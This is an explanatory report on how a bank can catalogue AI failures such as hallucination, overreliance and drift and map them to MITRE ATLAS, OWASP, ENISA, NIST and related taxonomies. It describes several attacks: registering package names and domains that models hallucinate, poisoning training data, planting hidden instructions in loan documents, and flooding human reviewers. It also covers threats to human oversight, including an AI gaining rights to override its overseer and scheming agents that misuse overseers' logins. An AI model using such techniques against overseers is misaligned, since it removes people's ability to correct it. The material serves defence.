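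The right response to drift depends on its cause. If customers' habits have changed, the bank should retrain the filter on recent payments, but if the drift comes from poisoning, retraining on those payments would complete the attack. Retraining automatically whenever the PSI crosses a threshold is therefore risky, even though it is convenient for ordinary drift.

Better evidence comes from outside the monitoring data. Data provenance records show where each training example came from and who could alter it, so an investigator can see who is behind the new pattern. A change in habits is more likely if the pattern comes from thousands of long-standing customers in many towns, while poisoning is more plausible if most of it comes from accounts opened in the same fortnight. The bank can also retrain a copy of the filter without data from the suspicious accounts and compare how the two versions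 treat known fraud.

Version records show whether anyone changed the system. They should cover the model, the system prompt, the searchable documents and the settings, with the time of each change and the person who approved it. If all of these match the approved versions and the new training data come from a trustworthy source, a change in the outside world probably caused the drift.

For a hosted model, the bank depends on the provider for part of that record. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss cryptographic attestation, in which protected hardware signs each response together with evidence of the exact configuration that produced it. Any change to the configuration would change the evidence. Attestation requires the provider's cooperation and costly new infrastructure. Testing the model from outside with fixed prompts requires neither, but a dishonest provider that recognises the prompts could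 adjust a new model to answer them like the old one.

Even a complete record may leave the motive unclear. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. A version record can show which line changed and who changed it, but investigators must establish separately whether that person meant harm. Until then, the bank should record the cause as undetermined and keep the suspicious data out of the next retraining.

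## When an attacker exploits a reliability failure

If investigators find an attacker behind a failure, they can fill in the actor, intent and technique fields, which are otherwise empty. MITRE's 2026.07 release of ATLAS includes techniques that match such failures. Each technique matches only the attack variant of a failure, meaning the cases in which somebody exploits it.

### Invented names that an attacker can register

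Suppose a programmer at the bank asks a coding assistant how to read scanned loan forms, and the assistant recommends a software package that doesn't exist. The installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But if an attacker has published a package under the invented name, the same command installs the attacker's code.

ATLAS divides this attack into two techniques. In AML.T0062, Discover LLM Hallucinations, adversaries question models to find nonexistent packages, commands, web addresses, organisations or email addresses in their answers. In AML.T0060, Publish Hallucinated Entities, they create something under one of those names and wait for a victim to use it. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) announced both techniques after a MITRE project on AI attacks and red-team exercises, whose partners included JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup.

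The attack works only under certain conditions. The model must invent something an attacker can register, such as a package name or web domain, rather than an event such as a bankruptcy, and the name must still be unregistered. The model must also invent the same name often enough for victims to see it, unlike DeepSeek-V3, which gave a different birthday each time. MITRE adds that different models have produced the same hallucinations, so a name found with one model may reach users of another. Finally, a programmer must install the package without checking where it comes from, which is overreliance.

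Because the name recurs, a tester can reproduce the problem, which is rarely possible with an invented birthday. This kind of hallucination is therefore much closer to what security people call a vulnerability. MITRE's entry on access to models (AML.T0040) gives hallucinations as an example of vulnerabilities that adversaries can find in a model and then use against applications built on it.

### Invented web domains

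Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for the same problem in web addresses. It sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models released in 2025 and collected 2.1 million different addresses. Of these, 809,455 (about 37%) led nowhere, and another 13,229 led to sites that threat intelligence systems already classed as malicious. Unit 42 wrote the prompts to provoke invented addresses, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. Newer models may also invent fewer addresses.

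An attacker can use only some of the dead addresses. About half (49.7%) were made-up pages on domains that real companies control. Another 39.5% had a made-up subdomain, the part in front of the main name, and 10.8% had an entirely invented domain. Unit 42 counts about 250,000 domains that anybody could register. Fewer than 88,000 addresses had entirely invented domains, so some of the made-up subdomains presumably also belonged to domains that nobody owned.

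Lowering the temperature, which MITRE recommends in CWE-1434 as a defence against invented packages, reduced the share of dead addresses from 43.1% at a temperature of 1.5 to 32.5% at 0.7, but the share was 34.6% at 0.1. A domain that a model still invents at 0.1 is especially useful to an attacker, because many users will get the same answer.

Unit 42 then watched for new registrations. Attackers registered some of the invented domains 18 to 51 days after the models first produced them. In one case, the models invented a domain for a postal service's online marketplace on 8 March 2026. An attacker registered it on 31 March and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected customers' payment and identity details.

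The attackers may not have got these names from a model, since a phisher can easily think of adding "login" or "business" to a brand. In one of Unit 42's six cases, an attacker imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates had registered the domain 11 months before the models produced it. The marketplace attacker did use an AI coding assistant, but the traces on the server show only that it helped to build the site. Unit 42 does not report that a chatbot sent anyone to the fake sites. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against such sites. On this evidence, MITRE's rating of AML.T0060 as "Demonstrated" seems right. The next rating up, "Realized", is for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

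Filters that block sites with a bad reputation will miss a newly registered domain because it has no history. But defenders can see new registrations, so a company can list the domain names that models invent for its brand and check whether anyone registers one. It can also delay requests to very new domains and let programmers install only approved packages. These limits matter most for AI agents, which can open an address and act on its contents without a person deciding anything.

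The company can also register an invented name before an attacker does. Suppose a coding assistant invents a package in 5% of its answers, attackers hold 10% of the invented names, and half of the programmers install packages without checking. The share of answers that lead to an installation of the attacker's code is then

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0025

or 25 in every 10,000. If the company claims every name first, this falls to zero, but the assistant still invents a package in 500 of every 10,000 answers.

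Defensive registrations could make an assistant appear to have improved when its answers are the same as before. If a tester counts a package as invented only when it is missing from the public registry, each registration removes a name from the count, even though the newly registered package does nothing useful. Comparing the answers with a copy of the registry from before the registrations avoids this error.

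### Making false output look trustworthy

The closest match for overreliance in ATLAS is AML.T0067, LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation. The adversary uses prompts to make a model's response look trustworthy, so that users don't notice the attack. According to MITRE, the adversary can manipulate parts of the response such as its wording, links, recommended next steps and citations.

In the loan case, the rival's hidden instruction could make the summariser describe the bankruptcy as confirmed and recommend refusal without further review. The attack depends on the attacker getting text to the model and on the officer judging the summary by its appearance. The experiment by Jones and colleagues, which used a persuasive advisor, came close to this situation.

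MITRE describes three citation variants: a wrong citation, an invented one, and a correct citation of data that the adversary supplied. The bank's check of cited lines can catch the first two, but not a correct citation of a forged letter, because the letter does support the statement. To catch that, the bank has to check who supplied the letter.

AML.T0066, Retrieval Content Crafting, covers such a letter even if it contains no hidden instruction. In that case, the summary is false even though the summariser makes no error.

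Attackers can also waste reviewers' time by flooding an AI agent with minor events or actions that need human review (AML.T0046). MITRE mentions only the wasted time, but an officer with hundreds of pending approvals will probably check each one less carefully. All of these techniques require an adversary, so none covers an officer who signs an ordinary false summary because of a backlog.

### STRIDE applied to human oversight

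*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks on the people who check AI systems. Several of the researchers work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The paper treats human oversight as an IT application and applies STRIDE to it. Its diagram puts the overseer inside the application, next to the AI system and the software for monitoring it.

They identify nine assets that need protection. Two are physical: the overseers' login details and sensitive data about users. The other seven are the three properties of the CIA triad and four conditions for effective oversight:

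- epistemic access, meaning that overseers understand the AI system well enough
- causal power, meaning that they can intervene in it
- self-control, meaning that they control their own actions
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want what the oversight is meant to achieve

*Threats to human oversight, adapted from Ditz and colleagues*

| STRIDE category | Example | Condition at risk |
|---|---|---|
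| Spoofing | An attacker steals an overseer's login details and acts in that person's name | Self-control |
| Tampering | A prompt injection or poisoned training data changes the AI system's behaviour | Epistemic access |
| Repudiation | Somebody bribes or threatens an overseer, who then hides forbidden actions in the logs | Fitting intentions (bribery), self-control (threats) |
| Information disclosure | An attacker intercepts data on its way to the overseer | None of the four; the loss is of confidentiality |
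| Denial of service | An attacker shuts down the monitoring software or the overseer's network | Epistemic access, causal power |
| Elevation of privilege | The AI system gains rights that let it override the overseer | Causal power |

Their worked example is an AI system that helps doctors diagnose eye diseases from retinal scans. To illustrate tampering, they imagine a patient wearing special contact lenses that the staff don't notice but that change the model's behaviour. The doctor, who is both user and overseer, then sees a manipulated result.

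Ditz and colleagues do not list overreliance without an attacker among the threats, although the four conditions could cover it. In their review of earlier research, they mention that fatigue can impair self-control and that poor working conditions can weaken motivation. But when they turn self-control into an asset for STRIDE, they define it as deciding "without malicious outside influence", a definition that a tired loan officer still meets. The training they recommend likewise prepares overseers for phishing, threats and bribes. It does not cover how to judge a plausible but false summary.

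Their list of conditions is still useful for a threat catalogue. Exhaustion and coercion can both take away an officer's self-control, so overreliance caused by exhaustion can have the same consequence as coercion. The bank can record the lost condition, here self-control, in one column and the cause in another.

The actor in this threat model doesn't have to be human. Ditz and colleagues include AI agents that scheme, which means pursuing objectives their users did not intend, for example by using an overseer's login details. A summariser that invents a bankruptcy is not scheming, because the invention serves no objective.

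### Drift with an attacker behind it

The opening table loosely linked drift to AML.T0031, Erode AI Model Integrity, but MITRE's description is narrower than the title suggests. It covers adversaries who degrade the model's performance with hostile inputs "to erode confidence in the system over time", and the victim wastes time and money repairing the system and doing its work by hand.

AML.T0031 doesn't fit most attacks on a fraud filter. Criminals who gradually train the filter to accept their payments want the bank to keep trusting it, because staff who checked payments by hand might catch them. The technique would better fit an extortionist who sends misleading payments until the bank switches the filter off.

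The criminals' method belongs under AML.T0020, named Training Data Poisoning in the 2026.07 release. It covers manipulated training data, labels, feedback and data collection. MITRE warns that the effects can persist after the poisoned data are gone. If the bank has already retrained the filter on the suspicious payments, it has to replace the model as well as delete them.

Other kinds of drift also have attack variants. For a supplier's silent update, the variant is AML.T0109, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull, in which an adversary publishes a sound component, waits until people rely on it and then releases a malicious version. A changed system prompt or a replaced lending manual can fall under AML.T0081, Modify AI Agent Configuration, if the summariser runs as an agent. The bank needs evidence of intent before it uses either reference.

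ATLAS also mentions ordinary drift, though not as an attack. In the safeguard Validate AI Model (AML.M0008), MITRE recommends monitoring for drift because it may indicate tampering or poisoning. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to check for an attacker, even though the drift may have another cause.

### How much of each entry the references cover

*Attack variants in ATLAS and the cases they leave out*

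| Catalogue entry | ATLAS technique | Cases covered | Cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | AML.T0060, AML.T0062 | Invented names that an attacker can register | Invented bankruptcies, wrong birthdays |
| Overreliance | AML.T0067 | Output that an attacker has made to look trustworthy | Ordinary false summaries that an officer signs unchecked |
| Drift | AML.T0020, AML.T0031, AML.T0109 | Poisoned data, hostile inputs, malicious updates | New shopping habits, higher interest rates, well-meant updates |

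A catalogue that maps its hallucination entry to AML.T0060 covers only a small part of that entry. Even among Unit 42's dead web addresses, about half were on domains that an attacker couldn't register. In a lending department, the share of hallucinations that an attacker could exploit this way may be close to zero, because loan summaries seldom recommend packages or websites. A team that follows the reference will restrict software installations and watch for new domains, but these controls won't stop the summariser from reporting bankruptcies that never happened.

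The cataloguer can avoid this by stating the scope next to the reference, for example "AML.T0060, attack variant, invented package names and web domains only". If the bank also uses coding assistants, splitting the entry in two is cleaner. The security team can then own the entry for exploitable names, and each application's managers the entry for ordinary hallucination.

Even a correctly scoped reference may not lead to a safeguard. D3FEND, MITRE's collection of defensive methods, connects attacks to defences through the "artifacts" an attack touches, such as files and messages. Its page for AML.T0060, *Publish Hallucinated Entities*, has no artifacts yet, and neither do its pages for *Discover LLM Hallucinations* and *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*.

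ATLAS's safeguards are more helpful. AML.M0020, Generative AI Guardrails, includes comparing a model's responses with trusted sources to detect hallucinated claims. This check can catch an invented bankruptcy whether or not an attacker caused it, so MITRE's best reference for ordinary hallucination is a match by control. AML.M0008 serves the same purpose for drift.

Overreliance has no equally good match. AML.M0018, User Training, teaches people to recognise deepfakes and phishing, but not ordinary mistakes made by the tools they use. MITRE also recommends human approval for an agent's high-impact actions, but this gives little protection if the person approves them without checking.

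## How the OWASP list has handled overreliance and misinformation

ATLAS has no technique for a loan officer who signs an ordinary false summary, but the 2023 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications covered this case in its ninth entry, Overreliance. OWASP replaced Overreliance with Misinformation in the 2025 edition and moved Misinformation up to seventh in August 2026. The entry's focus shifted from what users do to what the model produces, and it now also covers what other software does with the output.

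### Three definitions

OWASP (2023) summarised overreliance as "systems or people overly depending on LLMs without oversight", which could lead to misinformation, legal trouble and security vulnerabilities.

In *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, OWASP reversed this, making misinformation the main failure and overreliance a "related issue" that makes the effects worse. It defines misinformation as false or misleading model output that appears credible, and names hallucination as a major cause, along with biased training data and incomplete information. OWASP says models hallucinate when they fill gaps in their training data with statistical patterns, which fits the error about Kalai's birthday better than the miscounted letters in "DEEPSEEK".

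The 2026 definition adds influence on automated systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an AI agent's action. Ambiguous prompts now appear among the causes.

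*One entry in three editions*

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | LLM09 Overreliance | LLM09:2025 Misinformation | LLM07:2026 Misinformation |
| Failure | People or systems depend on a model without oversight | A model produces false information that seems credible | A model produces false or unsupported information that could influence a decision or action |
| In the loan case | The officer signs without checking | The summary contains an invented bankruptcy | The summary could cause a refusal, whether an officer or a program decides |

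If the officer checks the application form and catches the invented bankruptcy, nothing has gone wrong under OWASP's 2023 summary, because the officer provided the oversight. The invented bankruptcy is still misinformation under the later definitions. SecureFlag's *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a vendor's description that closely follows OWASP's 2026 wording in places, describes the core risk as wrong output that someone trusts and acts on, which would again exclude the caught error. A bank that counts misinformation incidents has to decide whether to include such near misses.

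References to the list also need a year. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) shows that LLM09 is now Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which concern the numerical representations that applications use to search documents. If a catalogue still labels overreliance "LLM09" without a year, readers who check the current list will find an entry about search instead.

### From warning the user to checking the action

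The 2025 entry has two "Example Attack Scenarios", but only one, the registration of invented package names described earlier, involves an attack. In the other, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough. Patients are harmed and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP states that this needs no attacker. Anyone who maps the entry as a whole therefore combines an attack variant with an ordinary failure.

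OWASP's examples of the risk also vary. Some are false statements, such as the court cases that ChatGPT made up, but in one example chatbots wrongly suggested that the value of certain unsupported medical treatments was still under debate. A check that looks only for invented facts could miss this error, because the chatbots overstated how open the question was.

OWASP had renamed the entry to describe the model's output, but four of its eight remedies still address people. OWASP recommends that users and trained reviewers cross-check the output, that the company explain the risks, that designers label AI-generated content and state its limits, and that staff receive training. Three other remedies improve or check the output itself: letting the model look up verified information while it writes, training it further, and validating important output automatically. The last remedy is secure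 coding practice. Warning users is probably the weakest remedy, because warnings generally didn't help people choose when to rely on a model in the experiments described earlier.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's recommendations for 2026 include grounding output in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. SecureFlag explains that, before a tool issues a refund, deletes something or changes a permission, the application should check the request, the authorisation and the actual state of the resource against an authoritative source.

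Suppose the bank lets an AI agent send refusal letters. The summariser reports a bankruptcy, and the agent calls the program that sends the letter. That program looks up the applicant in an official insolvency register, finds no record and holds the letter back. The check works however convincing the summary is, and it doesn't depend on an attentive officer. It should run outside the model, because a model asked to confirm its own statement may repeat the mistake. But it works only for facts recorded in a register, so it can't check the summariser's claim that an applicant's employment history is "unstable".

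### Drift has no entry

Drift has never had its own entry on the list. One reason is that the list covers applications of large language models, and most fraud filters and credit scorecards are not built on them.

The loan summariser is within scope, and some of its drift would show up as misinformation. If someone replaces the lending manual with an outdated copy, the summariser will present old rules as current ones. OWASP's advice to use current sources addresses that. But the misinformation entry covers drift only when it leads to false statements. A silent update might instead make the summariser refuse long files, which is a decline in performance without any false statement. OWASP's Supply Chain entry comes closer to covering a silent update because it concerns the integrity of models that a company obtains from others. Whether a well-meant update harms integrity is debatable, for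 the reasons given earlier.

### What the entry links to

Each entry in the 2025 edition had a section for references to related frameworks. In the Japanese translation, *LLM09:2025 誤情報 (Misinformation)*, that section lists only the ATLAS technique AML.T0048.002, Societal Harm. The same section on OWASP's English web page has no references. The translators probably didn't add the reference themselves, but a cataloguer should check the original document before citing it as OWASP's current mapping.

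The reference is at best a poor match by consequence. OWASP's 2025 entry lists security breaches, reputational damage and legal liability as harms, and these fall mainly on the company that runs the application. Air Canada's lost dispute with one traveller hardly counts as societal harm. AML.T0060 is now a much better reference for the scenario about invented packages, because it describes the same attack.

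OWASP removed these separate references in 2026. Invicti reports that a single appendix now maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and states which version of each framework OWASP used. The version matters for a framework that changes as often as ATLAS. Ten risks and nine frameworks make 90 cells, and the frameworks are of very different kinds:

- MITRE ATLAS and ATT&CK can match Misinformation only by attack variant or by consequence.
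- MITRE's CWE could match a missing check on the output.
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and NIST AI 600-1, its companion for generative AI, deal with risks whatever their origin.
- The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance lists safeguards, so a link to it is a match by control.
- The remaining three are OWASP's own: the lists for AI agents and for data security, and a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, which rates how severe a problem is.

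A full row for Misinformation could therefore contain nine correct references without a single match by cause.

DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes how OWASP also arranged the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring contains entry points, such as prompt injection. The middle ring contains amplifiers, such as excessive agency. The centre contains the impacts, which are disclosure of sensitive information, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources) and misinformation. An attack moves inwards from ring to ring. The version of the loan case with a hidden instruction fits this well, but an ordinary hallucination starts at the centre, with no entry point. If an agent then acts on it, the amplifier comes after the misinformation instead of before it. A cataloguer can therefore use the diagram to classify the harm correctly, but not to record how it began.

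Links from a bank's catalogue to OWASP fit better than the word "loose" in the opening table suggests. A bank can link its hallucination entry to LLM07:2026 by cause, with a note that the OWASP entry also covers false output from other causes. Overreliance matched an OWASP entry by cause only in the 2023 list. It links to the current entry by consequence, or by control where the remedy is a check before action.

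### 7,714 incidents and a vote

OWASP based its earlier editions on practitioners' judgment. For 2026 it also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. The security company ReversingLabs reports that the project built classifiers to read the records, and that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the final weight and the incidents for one quarter. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads, who did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgment.

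Two entries ranked very differently by vote and by incidents. Voters put Misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top by incidents. They put prompt injection first, though it would not have made the top ten by incidents alone.

A weighted average of ranks gives an idea of what a quarter weight can do. Suppose Misinformation was ninth in the vote and second by incidents. Its average would be

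0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25

which is close to its final place, seventh. With equal weights the average would be 5.5. OWASP must have done something more complicated, however, because prompt injection would average at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. That would put it behind Sensitive Information Disclosure, which finished second and on which, according to Invicti, the vote and the incidents fully agreed. Perhaps OWASP combined scores rather than ranks, so that a large lead among voters kept prompt injection first. In any case, the final place of Misinformation depends heavily on the weights that OWASP chose.

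The incident ranking depends on which databases OWASP used. The CVE rules make it hard to assign a CVE number to a hallucination, so most of the misinformation records probably came from the AI-harm database. If OWASP had used only vulnerability databases, Misinformation might have ranked near the bottom by incidents too. Huwyler's smaller study also found many unreliable outputs, but it too drew on a database of AI harms, so it can't show whether such databases exaggerate the problem.

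Classifiers also make mistakes, and even a low error rate can distort the count for one category. Suppose 300 of the 6,639 records concern misinformation, and the classifiers find all of them but mislabel 5% of the rest as misinformation. The 317 false cases would more than double the total. Records that fit several entries are another difficulty. If a hidden instruction makes a model leak customer data, a classifier that goes by the outcome will count the record as sensitive information disclosure rather than prompt injection.

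OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block it that few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried. Distinguishing the two explanations would take records of blocked attempts as well as successful ones. If the same effect applies to Misinformation, it may rank high partly because few teams check for it. That would be a good reason to spend more on checking, since a new safeguard can only prevent incidents that existing ones miss.

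Counts also don't measure severity. Invicti imagines a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent vulnerability and wastes three hours of an engineer's time. DCOD describes a real software package, postmark-mcp, that secretly copied emails from about 300 organisations. Each would be one record in a simple count.

The incident data are still useful because they show that false output has caused a good deal of publicly recorded trouble, but they don't show that the voters were wrong. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, points out that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm. A practitioner could know that hallucination is common and still rank it low because another department is responsible for accuracy.

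### Does misinformation belong on a security list?

That practitioner's view is defensible, because a security team uses a Top 10 to decide what to fix first and has few ways of making a model more accurate. OpenAI's security bounty excludes hallucinations on similar grounds. Ranking Misinformation high also pushes other risks down the list. Hidden Context Exposure (the leaking of instructions and other text that users aren't supposed to see) and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses each fell one place in 2026, and both would have kept their 2025 numbers if OWASP had left Misinformation off the list.

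The objection that an entry for false output applies to every application is weaker, because prompt injection applies almost as widely and hardly anybody wants to remove it from the list.

OWASP answers that models now do more than inform people. Their output calls tools, generates code and authorises actions, so the project leads describe misinformation as "a system-level failure". Suppose an agent that manages access to the bank's files wrongly concludes that a contractor belongs to the lending department and lets the contractor read applicants' records. This breaches confidentiality without an attacker, and the bank's security team can't dismiss it as a quality problem. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, seems to have both kinds of failure in mind. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), he recommends assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around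 what it can do.

However, OWASP already has an entry for many of these cases. Infosecurity Magazine describes Excessive Agency, third on the list, as covering damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. The access agent fits that description. In 2026, the project leads also said that once a model becomes an actor with tools and memory, the risk moves to OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. So the cases that best support including Misinformation partly belong under other headings. The remaining cases mostly involve a person believing false output, and the objection is strongest for those.

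Even so, the Misinformation entry adds fact-checking, which the recommended limits on agency don't supply. For Excessive Agency, OWASP advises giving agents fewer tools, with narrower functions and permissions. But a lending agent needs permission to send refusals, and it can reject a sound applicant over an invented bankruptcy without exceeding that permission. To prevent this, the bank has to check the facts before the letter goes out. An officer who signs the letters needs the same check, but the lending managers may be better placed than the security team to make sure it happens. So the question is who should own the entry, and the bank can decide that in its own register without waiting for OWASP to change the list.

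## How other catalogues make room for failures without an attacker

A bank that has decided who owns each failure still has to decide how to record it. Several published catalogues have a place for failures without an attacker. Some include malfunction in a list of attacks, some record causes separately from effects, some sort risks by harm or quality, and some add new categories. They differ most on overreliance, which several leave out.

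### A malfunction entry on a threat list

The smallest change is to keep the list of attacks and add one entry for failures without an attacker. ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists six main threats. Five are attacks or leaks, such as poisoning and evasion, and the sixth is "failure or malfunction of ML application". One example is an application that keeps going offline because the hosting company's service is too poor.

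ENISA's malfunction category excludes cases in which an algorithm is "not accurate enough" for the situations it encounters. This rules out hallucination and drift, although the category's title seems to cover them. An invented bankruptcy is a failure of accuracy, and so is a fraud filter that no longer fits its customers' habits. The boundary is unclear, though, because ENISA includes bias among the vulnerabilities behind a malfunction. A biased scorecard is often inaccurate for some group of applicants, so a cataloguer could reasonably include it or leave it out.

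The closest entry for overreliance is a sub-threat called human error. It covers mistakes that make the application fail, such as using it for a purpose nobody foresaw. But the loan officer uses the summariser for its intended purpose, and the software still works after the officer signs.

ENISA's most useful vulnerability for describing drift is "undefined indicators of proper functioning", meaning that nobody has decided how to tell whether the model works. ENISA lists it under both malfunction and poisoning. A bank without a drift monitor can therefore link the missing monitor to both threats, although ENISA has no entry for drift itself.

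*Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* (Burke, Capotondi and colleagues, 2024), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists nine threat categories. One of them, "Model Failure/Malfunctioning", includes hallucination, software bugs, hardware failures and operational errors. The taxonomy's definition of lost integrity covers accidental corruption as well as malicious changes. But its descriptions of the nine categories don't mention drift or overreliance.

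A single entry for bugs, broken hardware and hallucination easily fills the blank cell, but it is of little use to a risk officer because it groups failures that need different responses. When a server fails, an alarm goes off and engineers replace it, but a false loan summary triggers no alarm, and a new server won't make the next summary more accurate. If the register shows ten malfunctions last month, the officer has to open every record to find out which kind they were.

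The two malfunction entries can also mislead anyone who builds a crosswalk from titles. Their titles are almost the same, so they appear to cover failures with the same cause. Linking them is correct for a failed server but wrong for hallucination, which Burke and colleagues include but ENISA's rule on accuracy excludes.

Burke and colleagues also extend an attack category to cover accidents. Their "Data Poisoning" includes errors and biases already in the original data. A bank that trains its fraud filter on payments mislabelled by mistake would then have a poisoning incident even though nobody attacked it. A link from this category to AML.T0020, the ATLAS technique for poisoning, is correct only if somebody corrupted the data on purpose.

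Listing hallucination in a catalogue also doesn't settle how to assess it. Burke and colleagues distinguish weaknesses, such as limited training data, from vulnerabilities, which are specific cases that attackers can exploit. They then advise organisations to estimate the likelihood and impact of attacks, but there is no attack to estimate when a model invents a bankruptcy without an attacker's involvement.

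A catalogue can avoid much of this by giving hallucination (also called confabulation) its own entry, separate from server failures. The entry can record inaccurate output as an integrity issue and note that overreliance makes it worse. But overreliance then appears only as a remark in that entry, so nobody has to take responsibility for it or measure it.

### Separating the cause from the effect

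*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes attacks and accidents in the same terms, so it needs no special entry for accidents. It treats faults, errors and failures as threats to both dependability and security. A fault causes an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. A failure occurs when the system no longer delivers the service it should.

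*Illustration: faults, errors and failures at the bank*

| Case | Fault | Error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model guesses at something the application form doesn't support | The summary contains an invented bankruptcy | The bank refuses a sound applicant |
| Prompt injection | A rival plants an instruction in a document | The summary contains an invented bankruptcy | The bank refuses a sound applicant |
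| Overreliance | Officers have too little time to check | An officer treats a false summary as correct | The bank refuses a sound applicant |
| Drift | Honest customers start buying online | The filter scores their payments as too risky | The bank blocks honest payments |
| Poisoning | Criminals plant misleading payments | The filter scores one kind of fraud as too safe | The bank lets fraud through |

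Hallucination and prompt injection differ only in the fault column, so a cataloguer can see that they have different causes but the same consequence. The drift and poisoning rows have different faults and different failures, so a cataloguer needs a narrower reason to link them, such as a monitor that can detect both.

The same event can count as an error or a failure, depending on where the analyst draws the system boundary. A false summary is a failure if the system is the summariser, but only an error if the system is the whole lending department, because an officer could still correct it. Overreliance can then be classified as a missed chance to stop an error before it becomes a failure.

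Avižienis and colleagues also name four ways of dealing with faults: prevention, tolerance, removal and forecasting. For hallucination, prevention could mean training the model to abstain when it doesn't know. Tolerance could mean comparing each summary with the application form before a letter goes out. The bank can use removal when it finds a specific defect, such as a step that mixes up two customers' files. Forecasting means estimating how many false summaries to expect. The lack of a patch therefore affects only removal.

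Forecasting also suits failures that occur at a rate. *Dependability foundations*, a set of teaching slides based on the 2004 paper, mentions that aviation engineers use a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) as a design target. A bank could set a much less demanding target for false summaries and record it in the catalogue.

The slides define dependability as the property that lets people justifiably rely on a system's service. This definition helps with overreliance because it ties the right amount of reliance to the system's measured performance. If one summary in 100 is false and the bank tolerates only one unjustified refusal in 1,000, officers aren't justified in signing refusals without checking them, however much they trust the tool.

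Naming the fault can be difficult. The fault behind an invented bankruptcy could be a gap in the training data, a confusing form or the way the developer graded the model, and the bank may never learn which. The bank can still record the error and the failure, and enter the fault as unknown.

Other taxonomies record less about the cause of a failure and classify failures mainly by whether anyone intended them. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, separates intentional failures, which attackers cause, from unintentional ones. The researchers were responding to more than 200 papers in two years on how attacks can make machine learning fail. Hallucination and ordinary drift fit in the unintentional category, so they don't look like gaps in a list of attacks.

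The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks taken from other catalogues, codes each risk by the entity that causes it (such as a person or an AI system), by intent, and by timing (before or after deployment). The 2024 version covered 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks, according to *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025).

The invented bankruptcy is easy to code this way because an AI system caused it unintentionally, after deployment. Other cases are harder, since "intentional" can refer to the act or to the harm.

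*Illustration: two meanings of intent*

| Case | Who or what caused it | Was the act deliberate? | Was the harm deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | The applicant's rival | Yes | Yes |
| Invented bankruptcy | The model | No | No |
| Unread application form | The loan officer | Often, to save time | No |
| Shift to online shopping | Customers | Yes | No |
| Silent model update | The supplier | Yes | No |

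The supplier's update is intentional, like the rival's hidden instruction, if the word means a deliberate act, but unintentional, like the invented bankruptcy, if it means deliberate harm. The second meaning is more useful for mapping because ATLAS requires intent to harm. Recording separately whether the act and the harm were deliberate avoids the ambiguity.

These codes are too coarse to use alone. An invented bankruptcy, an invented package name and a biased credit decision can all be unintentional failures of an AI system after deployment, but they need different safeguards, so the MIT repository also sorts risks by subject.

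### Catalogues organised by harm or quality

NIST's guide to generative AI, AI 600-1, lists twelve risks regardless of who or what causes them. Hallucination appears as Confabulation, so a bank can link the two by cause. Overreliance falls under Human-AI Configuration, a broader category that covers how people and AI systems work together, so that link needs a note on its scope. The list does not include drift.

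Because these entries describe what goes wrong, the bank has to record the cause separately. If the register contains only the word "confabulation", the security team won't know whether to look for an attacker.

Harm depends on whose position one takes. Yadav and colleagues, at IBM and the University of Copenhagen, explored this with IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a taxonomy of risks for AI governance. They had a language model suggest people who might use or be affected by three AI systems, then used software based on the atlas to predict which risks applied to each kind of stakeholder. The predictions for eight kinds of stakeholder conflicted on 20 of 30 risks for a fraud detection system and on 10 of 47 for a medical diagnosis system.

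No real customers or fraud analysts took part, so these figures don't measure how often people disagree. The researchers also ignored rewordings of a description that produced no predictions, and counted a risk only if the software predicted it for all the others, so some of the conflicts may come from the wording. Still, a customer whose honest payment is blocked suffers a different harm from the analyst who has to review it, and an entry organised by harm should specify whose harm it means.

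The Fraunhofer catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues starts from the qualities a trustworthy system should have. An assessor could examine hallucination under three of the five risk areas in its reliability dimension: performance in standard cases, intercepting errors, and uncertainty. Drift belongs under another of the five, control of dynamics, and overreliance fits the separate dimension of autonomy and control.

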